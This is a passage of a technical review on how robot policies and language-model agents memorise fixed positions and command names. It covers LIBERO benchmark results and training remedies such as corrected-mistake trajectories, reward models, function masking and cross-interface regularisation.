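Robot policies can memorise physical positions. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, and produces robot movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as its training tasks, with only tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. Models that score above 90% on it may therefore have learned little more than where to reach.

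One of the training tasks is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was `xxx`. When they moved the bottle, the robot reached for its old position. Two of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units.

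The loss argument for fixed command lists applies here too, because if a training scene always comes with the same task, the model can choose the movement from the picture alone.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a scene that contained both alphabet soup and tomato sauce, replacing an instruction to pick up the soup with one to pick up the sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the soup. This is the closest parallel to an agent that writes `go to` when its prompt says `move to`. Fei and colleagues also found that one model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on LIBERO's object tasks, though blank instructions made it do much worse on long tasks.

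Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, added distracting text to the instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 92.5% to below 1%. Five of the seven models they tested were affected much less. The drop shows that instructions can influence a model's actions, so the claim that models tend to ignore them completely is too strong. OpenVLA-OFT may respond to the wording without understanding it, or the extra text may be too unlike its training data.

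Other drops on these benchmarks have little to do with memorised movements. In Fei and colleagues' tests, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved. Moving the camera changes every image, much as random names change every line of a prompt, and could make a policy fail even if it had memorised nothing. Comparing the effect of adding irrelevant objects to the scene with that of moving the target is a better test of memorisation. For several models, the extra objects made little difference, while moving the target caused a large drop. Newer models are also less fragile. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 80.0% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without training on them. It did worst when the arm started in a different position (60.8%) or the camera moved (65.7%).

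Robots are only partly comparable to agents that issue text commands. A simulated arm will carry out almost any movement, so there are no invalid actions to count, as there are when a parser rejects a verb from another environment. An arm that reaches for an old position is more like the household agent that searched rooms in the order it learned in training. The robots were also tested in the simulator they trained in, whereas Agent-FLAN carried its habits into a different environment.

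*ChunkAct* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent LIBERO-PRO results. The table averages the reported success rates over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, first when the instruction asks for something new and then when objects swap places.

| System | New instruction | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| π-RLinf | 51.8 | 48.3 |
| Harness VLA | 77.5 | 80.0 |
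| ChunkAct | 83.0 | 84.5 |

The first three systems turn images and instructions directly into movements. In the last two, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol reads the instruction and calls separate tools to locate objects, move the arm and grasp. ChunkAct also groups these steps into routines that run without calling the language model unless something fails.

The language model does not account for the whole improvement. ChunkAct's routines still succeeded 57.5% of the time when Xu and colleagues ran them without a language model, more than the 50.0% that π-RLinf averaged over both kinds of change. The researchers discarded every recorded coordinate when they built the routines, so the robot has to find each object afresh in the current camera image.

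## Training on corrected mistakes and broader data

Developers can't remove the commands from a language-model agent's training data, as they can with a robot's recorded coordinates, because the agent has to learn to write commands. Many have instead mixed in other material, varied the environments, or added mistakes for the agent to correct.

### Chat data and conversational formats

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, mixed 1,866 filtered trajectories from six environments with ordinary chat conversations. Training maximised

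$$J(\theta) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{chat}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

where $y$ is the model's reply, $x$ is everything before it and $\eta$ is the weight on the trajectories. They tried values of $\eta$ from 0 to 1 and kept 0.2, which gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best held-out score. The table shows held-out scores on a scale where 1 is the average of the models they compared.

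| Llama 2 | Untuned chat model | Trajectories only | Chat data only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 13B | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 70B | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.40 |

Training on trajectories alone badly damaged the two smaller models, and training on chat data alone did about as well as the mixture. Only the largest model clearly gained from having both. Zeng and colleagues took their results as a sign that tuning had activated existing abilities rather than caused overfitting. That is hard to accept for every environment, because AgentLM's WebShop scores collapsed in later renaming tests. Chat conversations can preserve a model's general abilities, but they contain no WebShop prompts, so the WebShop command list stays as constant as before and the agent still doesn't need to read it.

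Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, changed the format of the training data. They found that the loss on formatted parts of the data soon fell to 0.04 while the loss on the content was still 0.54, and concluded that the model was overfitting to the format before it had learned to reason. They rewrote 90% of the trajectories as conversations in which the assistant gives each piece of an action in reply to a short prompt. They computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model wasn't trained to produce the prompts. They left the other 10% in the ReAct format and gave more weight to reasoning than to choosing a tool.

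Agent-FLAN also added examples where calling a tool would be wrong, either because the prompt offered none or because the user only wanted to chat. This raised the score on its own test of unwanted tool use from 84.5 to 89.1. On the held-out ScienceWorld benchmark, Agent-FLAN scored 20.0, compared with 16.8 for the AgentTuning recipe with the same amount of data and 5.9 for untuned Llama 2.

The rewriting changes the labels around an action but keeps the action's name, so it gives the agent no new reason to look up `take` in the prompt. Fu and colleagues changed the word order in ALFWorld and found that Agent-FLAN kept using the old one. The seven data sources also provide limited variety, since 93% of the original samples came from one of them, ToolBench, a collection of calls to web services.

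### A game master, a player and a verifier

For AgentRefine, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the environments as well as the trajectories. The process resembles a tabletop role-playing game.

It starts with a *persona*, a one-line description of a person, taken from a large public collection. One example is a recent graduate who has joined an IT department and wants to learn UNIX administration. From this, GPT-4o writes a script with places, objects, a goal and a list of permitted actions. The goal in this example is to find a file called `config.cfg` and set `mode=on`. Each action has a regular expression (a pattern that valid commands must match) and a list of valid arguments. The script also includes irrelevant places and objects to make mistakes more likely.

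GPT-4o then plays both the game master and the player. The player writes a thought and an action, as in ReAct. The game master describes the result and flags three kinds of error: a command in the wrong form, an action in the wrong place, and an action that achieves nothing, such as going north and then immediately back south. In the example, the player writes `ls config.cfg` and the game master replies that the command format is invalid.

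A separate program, the verifier, checks the result. If the player wrote an invalid command and the game master missed it, the verifier keeps the turns before that point and has GPT-4o continue from there. It also requires the player to finish the task. A trajectory with fewer than two corrected errors is rewritten from the start. The verifier can't fully check actions such as editing or searching, because they accept almost any argument.

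The loss skips the erroneous turns. In the notation used earlier for agent tuning, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(h_t, a_t \mid i, u, c_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 if the game master flagged the action at turn $t$ and 1 otherwise. The flagged turn stays in the history $c_{t-1}$ of every later turn. The model is therefore not trained to write `ls config.cfg`, but it is trained to write the turn that comes after the error message.

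GPT-4o's flags are sometimes wrong. Human annotators disagreed with it on nine of 50 turns it had marked as wrong and three of 50 it had marked as right. Training therefore skips some good turns and includes a few bad ones.

This design addresses two causes of carry-over. Each script has its own action list, so an agent can no longer do just as well by memorising one list. The corrections also discourage the copying that Gumaan measured, because the agent repeatedly sees a failed command in its history and learns to write a different one.

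### AgentRefine against the untuned model

Fu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 32,000 of these trajectories. The table shows success and progress rates in per cent. An asterisk marks results from environments the agent had trained in. PDDL is a set of planning puzzles.

| Environment | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (untuned) | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
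| ALFWorld | 22.4 / 46.1 | 61.9 / 76.9* | 67.2 / 79.7* | 44.8 / 63.8 |
| BabyAI | 45.5 / 56.5 | 47.3 / 61.4* | 25.0 / 35.3 | 37.5 / 50.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 7.8 / 41.1 | 18.9 / 47.5* | 1.1 / 10.9 | 14.4 / 42.6 |
| PDDL | 10.0 / 38.4 | 1.7 / 16.6 | 8.3 / 25.5 | 16.6 / 37.8 |
| Jericho | 0.0 / 24.3 | 0.0 / 12.9 | 0.0 / 10.1 | 10.0 / 32.3 |

AgentRefine beat Agent-FLAN in all four environments that were new to both, and beat AgentGym in the two that were new to AgentGym. This is good evidence that training on invented environments prepares agents for new environments better than training on a handful of real ones.

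The case for AgentRefine is much weaker against the untuned chat model, which did better on BabyAI (45.5% against 37.5%). Over the 282 tasks outside ALFWorld, AgentRefine's success rate works out at 23.7% and the chat model's at 22.7%, a difference of three tasks. AgentRefine's progress rate on the same tasks is 44%, against 45% for the chat model. Its one large advantage is on ALFWorld, where it completed twice as many tasks as the chat model. It also did better on HotpotQA, where agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia (37.0% exact answers against 29.3%).

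The comparison is a little unfair to AgentRefine, which started without the chat model's general training. But a developer choosing between the two would care about the scores, and larger models make the choice easier. With 70 billion parameters, AgentRefine completed about 33% of the tasks outside ALFWorld and the untuned chat model 46%. AgentRefine wasn't ahead in any of the five environments. (Fu and colleagues had to halve the maximum length of the training examples at this size, which may have hurt it.)

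The reported scores are also somewhat inflated, because Fu and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data and reported the checkpoint with the best average results. A lead of three tasks could easily come from that selection. The average over all five environments was also uneven as they added data. Success was 26.4% with 4,000 trajectories, 30.6% with 8,000, 33.9% with 16,000, 30.5% with 32,000 and 38.2% with 64,000. The dip at 32,000 is probably noise. The 38.2% is far above the chat model's 22.6% and harder for selection to explain, though the gain could again come mostly from ALFWorld.

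When Fu and colleagues let AgentRefine sample at random instead of always writing its most probable output, its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 44.8% to an average of 60.1% over ten runs. Agent-FLAN's fell from 67.2% to 54.7%. Random sampling may have broken AgentRefine out of loops that its training in correcting mistakes had not eliminated.

### Corrections or variety

Fu and colleagues trained four models on 8,000 trajectories each to find out which part of the recipe mattered. The held-out columns below are averages over the four environments other than ALFWorld, weighted by number of tasks. The last column is the average success rate on ALFWorld across its original commands and the four edited versions.

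| Version | Held-out success | Held-out progress | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld, original and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 22.2 | 40.9 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Mistakes and corrections present, but no loss on the corrections | 19.5 | 34.5 | 40.3 | not tested |
| No mistakes or corrections | 16.3 | 31.8 | 49.3 | 48.8 |
| Loss on the mistakes too | 12.4 | 25.9 | 29.9 | not tested |

Training agents to reproduce the mistakes did the most harm, worsening performance in almost every environment. Fu and colleagues report a drop of nearly 75% on ScienceWorld, but by their own figures, success fell 57% and progress fell 43%.

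Removing the corrections lowered success and progress in all four held-out environments but made no difference on ALFWorld, with or without the edits. Correcting mistakes therefore seems to help an agent in some unfamiliar environments, but it doesn't explain why AgentRefine copes with renamed commands. The variety of invented environments is a better candidate, since both versions had it, but AgentRefine may also cope because it had never memorised ALFWorld's names. Variety more plausibly explains why both versions completed almost half the tasks in an environment they had never seen.

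Halving the data to 4,000 trajectories cut the average in the last column to 31.0%. The agent scored lowest, at 13.4%, when the space in `countertop 1` was removed. Fu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters most for robustness. But halving the trajectories also removes many of the invented environments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of amount from that of variety. Researchers could separate them by training one agent on 8,000 trajectories from 100 environments and another on 8,000 trajectories from thousands of environments.

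Data quality also matters. Training on unverified data, which included unflagged invalid commands, gave an average of 25.7%. The model used to generate the data seems to matter less. With 4,000 trajectories from DeepSeek-V2.5, an open model, the agent completed about 19% of the held-out tasks, well above Agent-FLAN's 12%.

### Skipping errors and inventing worlds in later agents

Other developers have since adopted the masked loss, often for trajectories where the mistakes were accidental. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on 18,000 attempts to fix bugs. They found failed tool calls by searching the terminal output for error messages, and excluded those turns from the loss. They kept turns where the error came from reproducing the bug or running a test, since programmers often want to see a test fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the 8-billion-parameter agent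 scored 42.2% with the masking and 40.2% without it, and the 32-billion-parameter agent scored 52.6% with it and 50.4% without.

That is a far smaller effect than in AgentRefine, perhaps because AgentRefine's data contain mistakes by design. Tao and colleagues also tested their agents on the same kind of task they had trained on, so the gain is only weak evidence that the agents would do better on new interfaces. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) has the same limitation. Its agents, which learned from corrected mistakes, beat agents trained only on flawless trajectories by 9.4% on WebShop, and on ALFWorld by 4.1% in familiar rooms and 10.3% in new ones. *Let It Flow* (2025) and *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) describe similar masking for a software agent and a satellite-image agent.

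The mistakes that GPT-4o invents for a player may differ from those the trained agent makes. An agent that writes `go to` because of its ALFWorld training can learn to correct this habit only if the habit appears in the data. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates phone apps, describes a way to collect such errors. The agent attempts tasks itself, and a stronger teacher model scores each action and takes over to show how to recover. As the agent improves, its easy mistakes disappear and the data shift to harder ones. The same procedure could work for carry-over if the agent made its attempts in environments with new command names.

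Training in invented environments has also become more common, increasingly with reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used about 2,000 tasks from a collection covering 1,000 synthetic environments. This stage of training raised scores by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 on the retail part of Tau2, two tests of tool use. *Agent-World* (2026) compares its method with five others that generate environments. Gains like these on unfamiliar tests are evidence against the crudest kind of carry-over, because an agent that kept writing old tool names would have gained little.

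An agent trained in many invented environments can still memorise whatever stays the same across them. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), four small models learned to search by answering questions about fictional universes, and improved on all six benchmarks. Because the universes were fictional, the models couldn't answer from memory. But if the search command has the same name in every universe, an agent can memorise that name just as it could in a single environment.

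Because agents did worst in environments with many commands, Gu and colleagues propose training on more examples of each command, perhaps in simple trajectories that focus on one tool, and introducing the tools in stages. This might teach an agent what `take` does, but it wouldn't by itself teach the agent to look for a new name, since every added example would still call the action `take`.

### A trained judge for an untuned agent

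Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, avoid the problem by training a *reward model*, a second model that scores the agent's actions, and leaving the model that writes the agent's commands unchanged. They chose this approach after an experiment in which they trained either the agent itself (the policy) or only a reward model on a single environment, then tested in three. Each cell shows the change in score, in points, after training the policy and after training the reward model.

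| Trained on | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +3.6 / +9.0 | −34.3 / +5.7 | −44.4 / +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | −8.4 / −2.1 | +36.5 / +7.0 | −33.2 / −0.1 |
| ScienceWorld | −42.7 / 0.0 | −35.1 / +4.8 | +20.9 / +14.4 |

Training the policy made it worse in every environment except the one it was trained in. The reward model did little harm anywhere, but it improved results on ALFWorld much less than training the policy there did. Xia and colleagues suspect that a tuned policy overfits to action sequences it has seen and suppresses valid ones it hasn't seen. They didn't count how often the policy reused old commands, so some of the damage may have had other causes.

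The full method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a Llama 3 8B agent on a quarter of the expert trajectories from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. This agent only collects data.

2. For each remaining task, let it build a tree of possible attempts. In each of 40 rounds, the search picks a promising point in the tree, samples up to five next actions there, and plays each one through to the end. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the average final reward of the attempts that passed through it. To choose where to continue, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the next state $s$ with the highest $V(s) + 0.5\sqrt{\ln N(s') / (1+N(s))}$, where $N$ counts visits and $s'$ is the state before. The second term favours states that the search has rarely tried.

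3. Train another copy of Llama 3 8B to predict these values, by minimising the mean squared error $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (\hat V(s_t) - V(s_t))^2$. Here $N$ is the number of states in the training data.

4. Let an untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct do the task, with the reward model choosing among its outputs. In *Best-of-5*, the untuned model makes five complete attempts and the reward model picks one. In *beam search*, the reward model keeps the five best partial attempts at every step, and the untuned model proposes five next actions for each.

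Over nine environments, the untuned model averaged 52.7 on its own, 61.5 with Best-of-5 and 63.3 with beam search. An untrained Llama 3 8B choosing among five attempts scored 52.1, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. In the six environments the reward model hadn't trained on, the weighted average rose from about 51 to 60 with Best-of-5. The score rose by 18.5 points on BabyAI but fell by 4.4 on the PDDL puzzles.

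The abstract reports a lead of 4.0 points over the best general agent. That figure compares beam search with AgentGym and leaves out ATLAS, a tuned agent that scored 64.9 in the same comparison. But ATLAS had trained in seven of the nine environments, so its higher score is weaker evidence of how well it performs in new ones.

Xia and colleagues repeated Fu and colleagues' four edits to ALFWorld. With Best-of-5, the success rate was 54.5% with the original commands and averaged 51.3% across the edits. This is a stronger test than AgentRefine's because the reward model was trained on ALFWorld's original commands and scores attempts mainly by their actions, so it could have learned to score the old wording higher. If the untuned model alone would have scored about what it did in Fu and colleagues' test (22.4% with the original commands and 20.9% with the edits), the reward model added 32 points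 with the original commands and 30 with the edited ones. This estimate is rough because the two papers' setups differ somewhat, but it suggests that most of what the reward model had learned still applied after the commands changed.

The reward model also works for models it wasn't trained with, raising Llama 3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.9. But it can only select from what the policy generates, and a 1-billion-parameter model gained just 2.9 points. It can also select worse answers, as when Qwen2.5-14B's score on a set of tools for looking up information fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

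All this takes a lot of computing. The search covered 12,092 tasks with up to 200 attempts each, or at most 2.4 million attempts, although merging identical actions and reusing earlier attempts reduced the number. A smaller search may be enough, since a reward model trained on only about 4,000 states still reached 57.6. Using the trained reward model still takes extra computing, because best-of-5 needs five full attempts for every task and beam search considers up to 25 actions at every step. Both methods also need an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is easy in a simulated kitchen, but an agent in a real shop can't place five orders and keep only the one a judge selects.

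## Training on changing action names

An agent can do well in training by remembering command names only if the names stay the same. Suppose developers rename ALFWorld's commands in every training example, in both the prompt and the recorded actions, so that `take` becomes `kvx` in one example and `r7t` in the next. A policy that ignores the command list would almost never write the right string. One that picks a string at random from a list of ten would be right a tenth of the time, with a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on the name. A policy that reads the descriptions and is right 95% of the time would have a loss of 0.051, much lower than it could get by remembering names.

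The agent can still learn other shortcuts when action names change. If the commands are always listed in the same order, it can learn that the third one picks things up, whatever its name and description.

### Random strings

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) call this kind of renaming *function masking* in *Hammer*. They trained models for function calling, where a model reads a request and a list of functions and writes the right call. They replaced the names of functions and arguments with random strings, made the same replacements in the target answers, and kept the descriptions of what each function and argument does. For example, they wanted to stop a model that has learned to give an argument called `timeout` a whole number of seconds from doing so when the description specifies text such as "10s".

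When Lin and colleagues masked the function names in a test set, the score of an existing model, xLAM-1B-fc, dropped sharply, while their own model lost much less. That test favours their model, which was trained on random strings in place of names. A harder comparison uses ordinary names, with both models built on the DeepSeek-Coder family. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with masking averaged 74.9 over five test sets, and xLAM averaged 67.7. Both were trained on the same 60,000 examples, but Lin and colleagues added 7,500 in which no function fits the request, so masking may not account for the whole difference.

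They also varied the share of masked examples while training a small model on one dataset, Seal-Tools. More masking slowed its learning on Seal-Tools but improved its results on another benchmark, API-Bank. Familiar names help a model as long as they stay the same, and masking prevents it from relying on them.

In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve visual puzzles with tools that, for example, find a path or insert one image into another. They gave the tools random names in both supervised and reinforcement training, and had another model reword the tools' descriptions. The supervised stage covered only jigsaw puzzles, the reinforcement stage added spatial planning and questions about web pages, and the test used entirely new tool definitions.

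| Training | Spatial planning | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| Fixed names in both stages | 28.0 | 59.2 |
| Random names in the supervised stage only | 47.3 | 90.6 |
| Random names in both stages | 78.9 | 83.5 |

Training with fixed names did not improve spatial planning once the tools had new definitions. The jigsaw score fell from 83.5 after supervised training with fixed names to 59.2 after reinforcement learning with fixed names. Using random names in both stages helped planning most, but led to lower jigsaw scores than using them in the supervised stage alone. Song and colleagues changed the tools' descriptions along with their names, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

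### Varying more of the interface

Robotics researchers often vary the friction, lighting and textures in a simulator so that a robot copes with the real world. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea, called *domain randomisation*, to tool use. Their recipe, ToolRL-DR, changes only the roughly 4,000 training examples in an existing reinforcement-learning recipe, ToolRL. The changes include typos in the request, reworded descriptions, extra tools with the same name as the correct one, and labels that give each tool's cost or speed. Only two of the 16 kinds of change alter the correct tool's name, by abbreviating it. ToolRL-DR is therefore a broad form of *multi-interface training*, in which the interface varies between examples, and only partly addresses memorised names.

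With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on altered tasks rose from 40.4% with ordinary ToolRL to 46.3%, while accuracy on unaltered tasks stayed at about 64%. Most kinds of change in the test also appeared in training, so Zhou and colleagues measured transfer by leaving the cost and speed labels out of the training data. Accuracy on tasks with those labels still rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when training included them. Roughly a third of the improvement was therefore possible without training on that kind of change.

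The ToolRL-DR agent was also better than the ordinary ToolRL agent at retrying after a tool returned an error, although it had never practised this. Such errors lowered its score by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary agent. The researchers call this their most surprising finding. But the untuned model lost only 23.7 points, so ToolRL-DR may largely have prevented damage that ordinary training does. A model fine-tuned on the clean data by supervised learning lost 57.7 points, nearly its whole score.

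Other researchers mix clean and altered versions of the same tasks. Lv and colleagues' supervised agent had come to depend on memorised tool names. They replaced 30% of its training trajectories with altered ones. Some had rewritten tool names and documentation, some included an unexpected reply that the agent had to act on, and others included a fatal error after which it had to give up. The test included a familiar tool with a new description that prohibited its use. The table shows how much lower accuracy was than without such changes.

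| Training | Drop in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| None | 29.8 |
| Clean trajectories only | 50.4 |
| With fatal errors | 38.9 |
| With unexpected replies | 30.1 |
| With rewritten names and documentation | 14.9 |
| With all three | 4.1 |

Rewriting names and documentation helped most, as one would expect if the agent had been relying on names. The other two changes did not alter the names but also helped, perhaps because they led the agent to read more of its prompt. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) similarly reports that agents trained with disturbances in their environments improved on both disturbed and clean benchmarks.

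### Comparing two interfaces during training

All these methods score each training example separately. An agent can succeed under every interface it trains on and still rely on a shortcut that fails under a new one. Tajdini and colleagues therefore penalize the agent for acting differently under two equivalent interfaces, a method they call *Cross-Interface Policy Regularization* (CIPR).

CIPR first replaces all names with neutral identifiers, so `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. Descriptions and argument values stay the same. Unlike function masking, it also hides the names when the agent is in use. A small program called an adapter translates the incoming tool list into neutral names and translates the agent's calls back.

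The training program then builds a second version of each tool list:

1. It adds an inferior copy of every tool. The copy's description may call it deprecated or slower, or the copy may lack an argument that the task needs.
2. It gives all the tools new neutral identifiers.
3. It shuffles the tools and their arguments.

Because the program made these changes itself, it can match each tool in one list to its equivalent in the other and compare the agent's choices, even though the correct calls use different tokens. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes a related penalty that compares tokens directly under clean and disturbed prompts. That works if the answer should be the same under both, but after a renaming the agent should write `function_42` where it previously wrote `function_01`.

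For each decision $t$, CIPR calculates the probability of every tool $a$:

$$P_t(a) = c_t\,\frac{w_t(a)}{\sum_b w_t(b)}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the probability that the agent opens a tool call, and $w_t(a)$ is the probability that it then writes the name of tool $a$. The sum is over all the tools on the list. The agent answers without a tool with probability $1-c_t$.

In an invented example, a user asks for tomorrow's weather, and the agent has one tool for forecasts and another for past weather. The agent makes a tool call 90% of the time under both sets of tool names. When it does, it picks the forecast tool 90% of the time under the first set, but only 60% of the time under the second.

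| Action | First set of names | Second set of names |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | `function_01`: 0.81 | `function_42`: 0.54 |
| Past weather | `function_02`: 0.09 | `function_17`: 0.36 |
| Answer without a tool | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The *rescoring* term compares such distributions along a single response. The program changes the tool names in the prompt and the response, and averages the difference over the response's $n$ decisions:

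$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rescore}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[P_t]\big).$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution under the first set of names and $Q_t$ the one under the second. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. In the example it is

$$0.54\ln\frac{0.54}{0.81} + 0.36\ln\frac{0.36}{0.09} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.28.$$

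The symbol sg means that training treats the first distribution as fixed, so only the second moves towards the first. If the agent prefers the wrong tool under the first set of names, this term teaches it the same mistake under the second set, and only the ordinary task loss can correct it.

The rescoring term holds the agent's reasoning fixed, which makes sense only if nothing but the names has changed. Once the list contains inferior copies, the agent should reason about them too. The *rollout* term therefore lets it write several fresh responses to each version of the prompt and compares the averages:

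$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rollout}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar Q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[\bar P]\big).$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average distribution with the first tool list, and $\bar Q$ is the average with the full second list. The program averages over the decisions in each response, then over the responses. Tajdini and colleagues used four responses per prompt.

An inferior copy doesn't exist in the first list, so its probability there is zero, which the program raises to $10^{-12}$ to keep the divergence finite. Suppose the first list's averages are again 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10, and that under the second list 0.10 of the probability moves from the forecast tool to its deprecated copy. The divergence is then about 2.4. Moving the same 0.10 to the past-weather tool instead would give a divergence of about 0.05. The rollout term is therefore mainly a heavy penalty for choosing inferior copies.

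The full loss adds both terms to the task loss with small weights (0.02 and 0.005):

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rescore}}] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rollout}}].$$

### Where the improvement comes from

Tajdini and colleagues tested CIPR on 2,501 single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with three groups of changes that they had kept out of training. One group adds typos or distracting tools. The other two add a costlier or slower equivalent of the correct tool. In one of these, the request is for the cheaper or faster tool, and in the other it includes no preference. The table shows mean accuracy (%) over the three groups. Standard training is ToolRL, and the multi-interface version uses the same second tool lists as CIPR but omits the two penalty terms.

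| Training | Names in the test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 40.6 | 76.4 |
| Standard | Neutral | 49.5 | 73.4 |
| Multi-interface | Neutral | 54.2 | 79.7 |
| CIPR | Neutral | 56.1 | 80.7 |

CIPR beats standard training by 15.5 points on the smaller model. Hiding the names at test time, with no further training, accounts for 8.9 of those points, varied interfaces add 4.7, and the penalty for inconsistency adds 1.9. On the larger model, hiding the names alone lowers the score, and the improvement comes mostly from varied interfaces, with a small contribution from the penalty. Each result comes from a single training run, so the penalty's small contribution could be partly due to chance.

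Hiding the names helps the smaller model so much because familiar names are misleading in the cost and speed tests. The costlier or slower tool keeps the familiar name and the better one gets a new name, so an agent that trusts the familiar name picks the wrong tool. With typos and distracting tools, however, CIPR scored only slightly higher than standard training with the original names (72.2% against 71.6%). The results are therefore better evidence about misleading names than about the plain renaming in PIPE.

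Some of the inferior copies in training carried a label such as "slower", and calling one counted as an error. This practice may have helped in the speed tests, although the researchers describe both the speed and cost tests as unlike anything in training. On the smaller model, CIPR's average lead over multi-interface training is 4.1 points in the speed tests and 0.7 in the cost tests, which is consistent with this explanation, but on the larger model the lead is 1.4 points in both.

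When the request asked for the cheaper or faster tool, removing the inferior copies reduced the smaller model's accuracy more than removing the penalty did. Accuracy was 53.6% with full CIPR, 51.7% without the penalty and 48.1% without the copies. When the researchers replaced copying and shuffling with a single extra tool, the agent learned a new shortcut based on tool order. The agent was right 70.8% of the time when the correct tool came before its costlier or slower equivalent and 16.5% of the time when the correct tool came after.

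CIPR also didn't teach the agent to distrust familiar names. With the original names and tool order, the CIPR agent scored 28.7% on these tests, about the same as the standard agent's 29.6%. With neutral names, they scored 60.5% and 59.7%. The CIPR agent had trained only on neutral names, so it had no practice disregarding a name's usual meaning.

### AgentLM on WebShop

WebShop is a more direct test of memorised commands. Renaming its two commands to `find` and `press` had cut AgentLM-7B's score from 78.9 to 5.5. Tajdini and colleagues trained a copy of the agent to behave like the original when the commands had neutral names. They used the rescoring term to keep the copy's choices the same when those names changed.

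The trained agent scored 76.0 with `find` and `press`, without an adapter. This recovers nearly all the points lost to the renaming, even though the training used neutral identifiers rather than English synonyms. With neutral names it scored 81.0, up from 75.7 before training.

It isn't clear how much the penalty contributed, because the WebShop experiment didn't include an agent trained on changing names without the penalty. A similar experiment in ScienceWorld would show whether the method still works when the agent has to find each command in a long list.

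Swapping the two original names still reduced the score to zero. An adapter avoids this by hiding the names, but the agent must then rely entirely on the tools' descriptions, so the adapter can't help if a description is wrong.

### When familiar names help

Neutral identifiers also remove useful information. On τ²-bench, which tests agents on multi-turn customer-service conversations, the standard Qwen3.5-4B agent with original names scored 76.0 on airline tasks and 66.7 on retail tasks. The CIPR agent with neutral names scored 68.0 and 57.3, and it also scored lower than the standard agent under all three groups of changes. The samples are small, particularly for airline tasks, but the results give no reason to prefer CIPR for long conversations.

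Neutral names had mixed effects on RoTBench, a benchmark that corrupts the names of tools and arguments. With a clean tool list, they lowered the standard 4B agent's accuracy from 42.9% to 37.1%. At a corruption level where half the tasks shuffle the tool names, pairing each name with another tool's description, they raised accuracy from 27.1% to 38.1%. Over all the corrupted lists, the multi-interface agent scored 49.0% with neutral names and the CIPR agent only 39.7%, so the penalty may have reduced accuracy here.

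The penalty can also reward inaction, because answering without a tool is one of the actions it compares. In the tests with no stated preference, the 4B CIPR agent chose the costlier or slower tool far less often than the standard agent, but it failed to call any tool on 388 more of the 30,012 tasks. The researchers trained their largest model, which had 9 billion parameters, only with CIPR, so how the benefit changes with size is unknown.

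### Changes that training did not include

Interfaces can change in ways other than renaming. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that merge tools, split them, or spread one action over several calls, while keeping the task the same. Most of the untuned models they tested handled new names well. Using a single tool that combined all the others was much harder, as was having to open a transaction, fill in each argument and then commit it.

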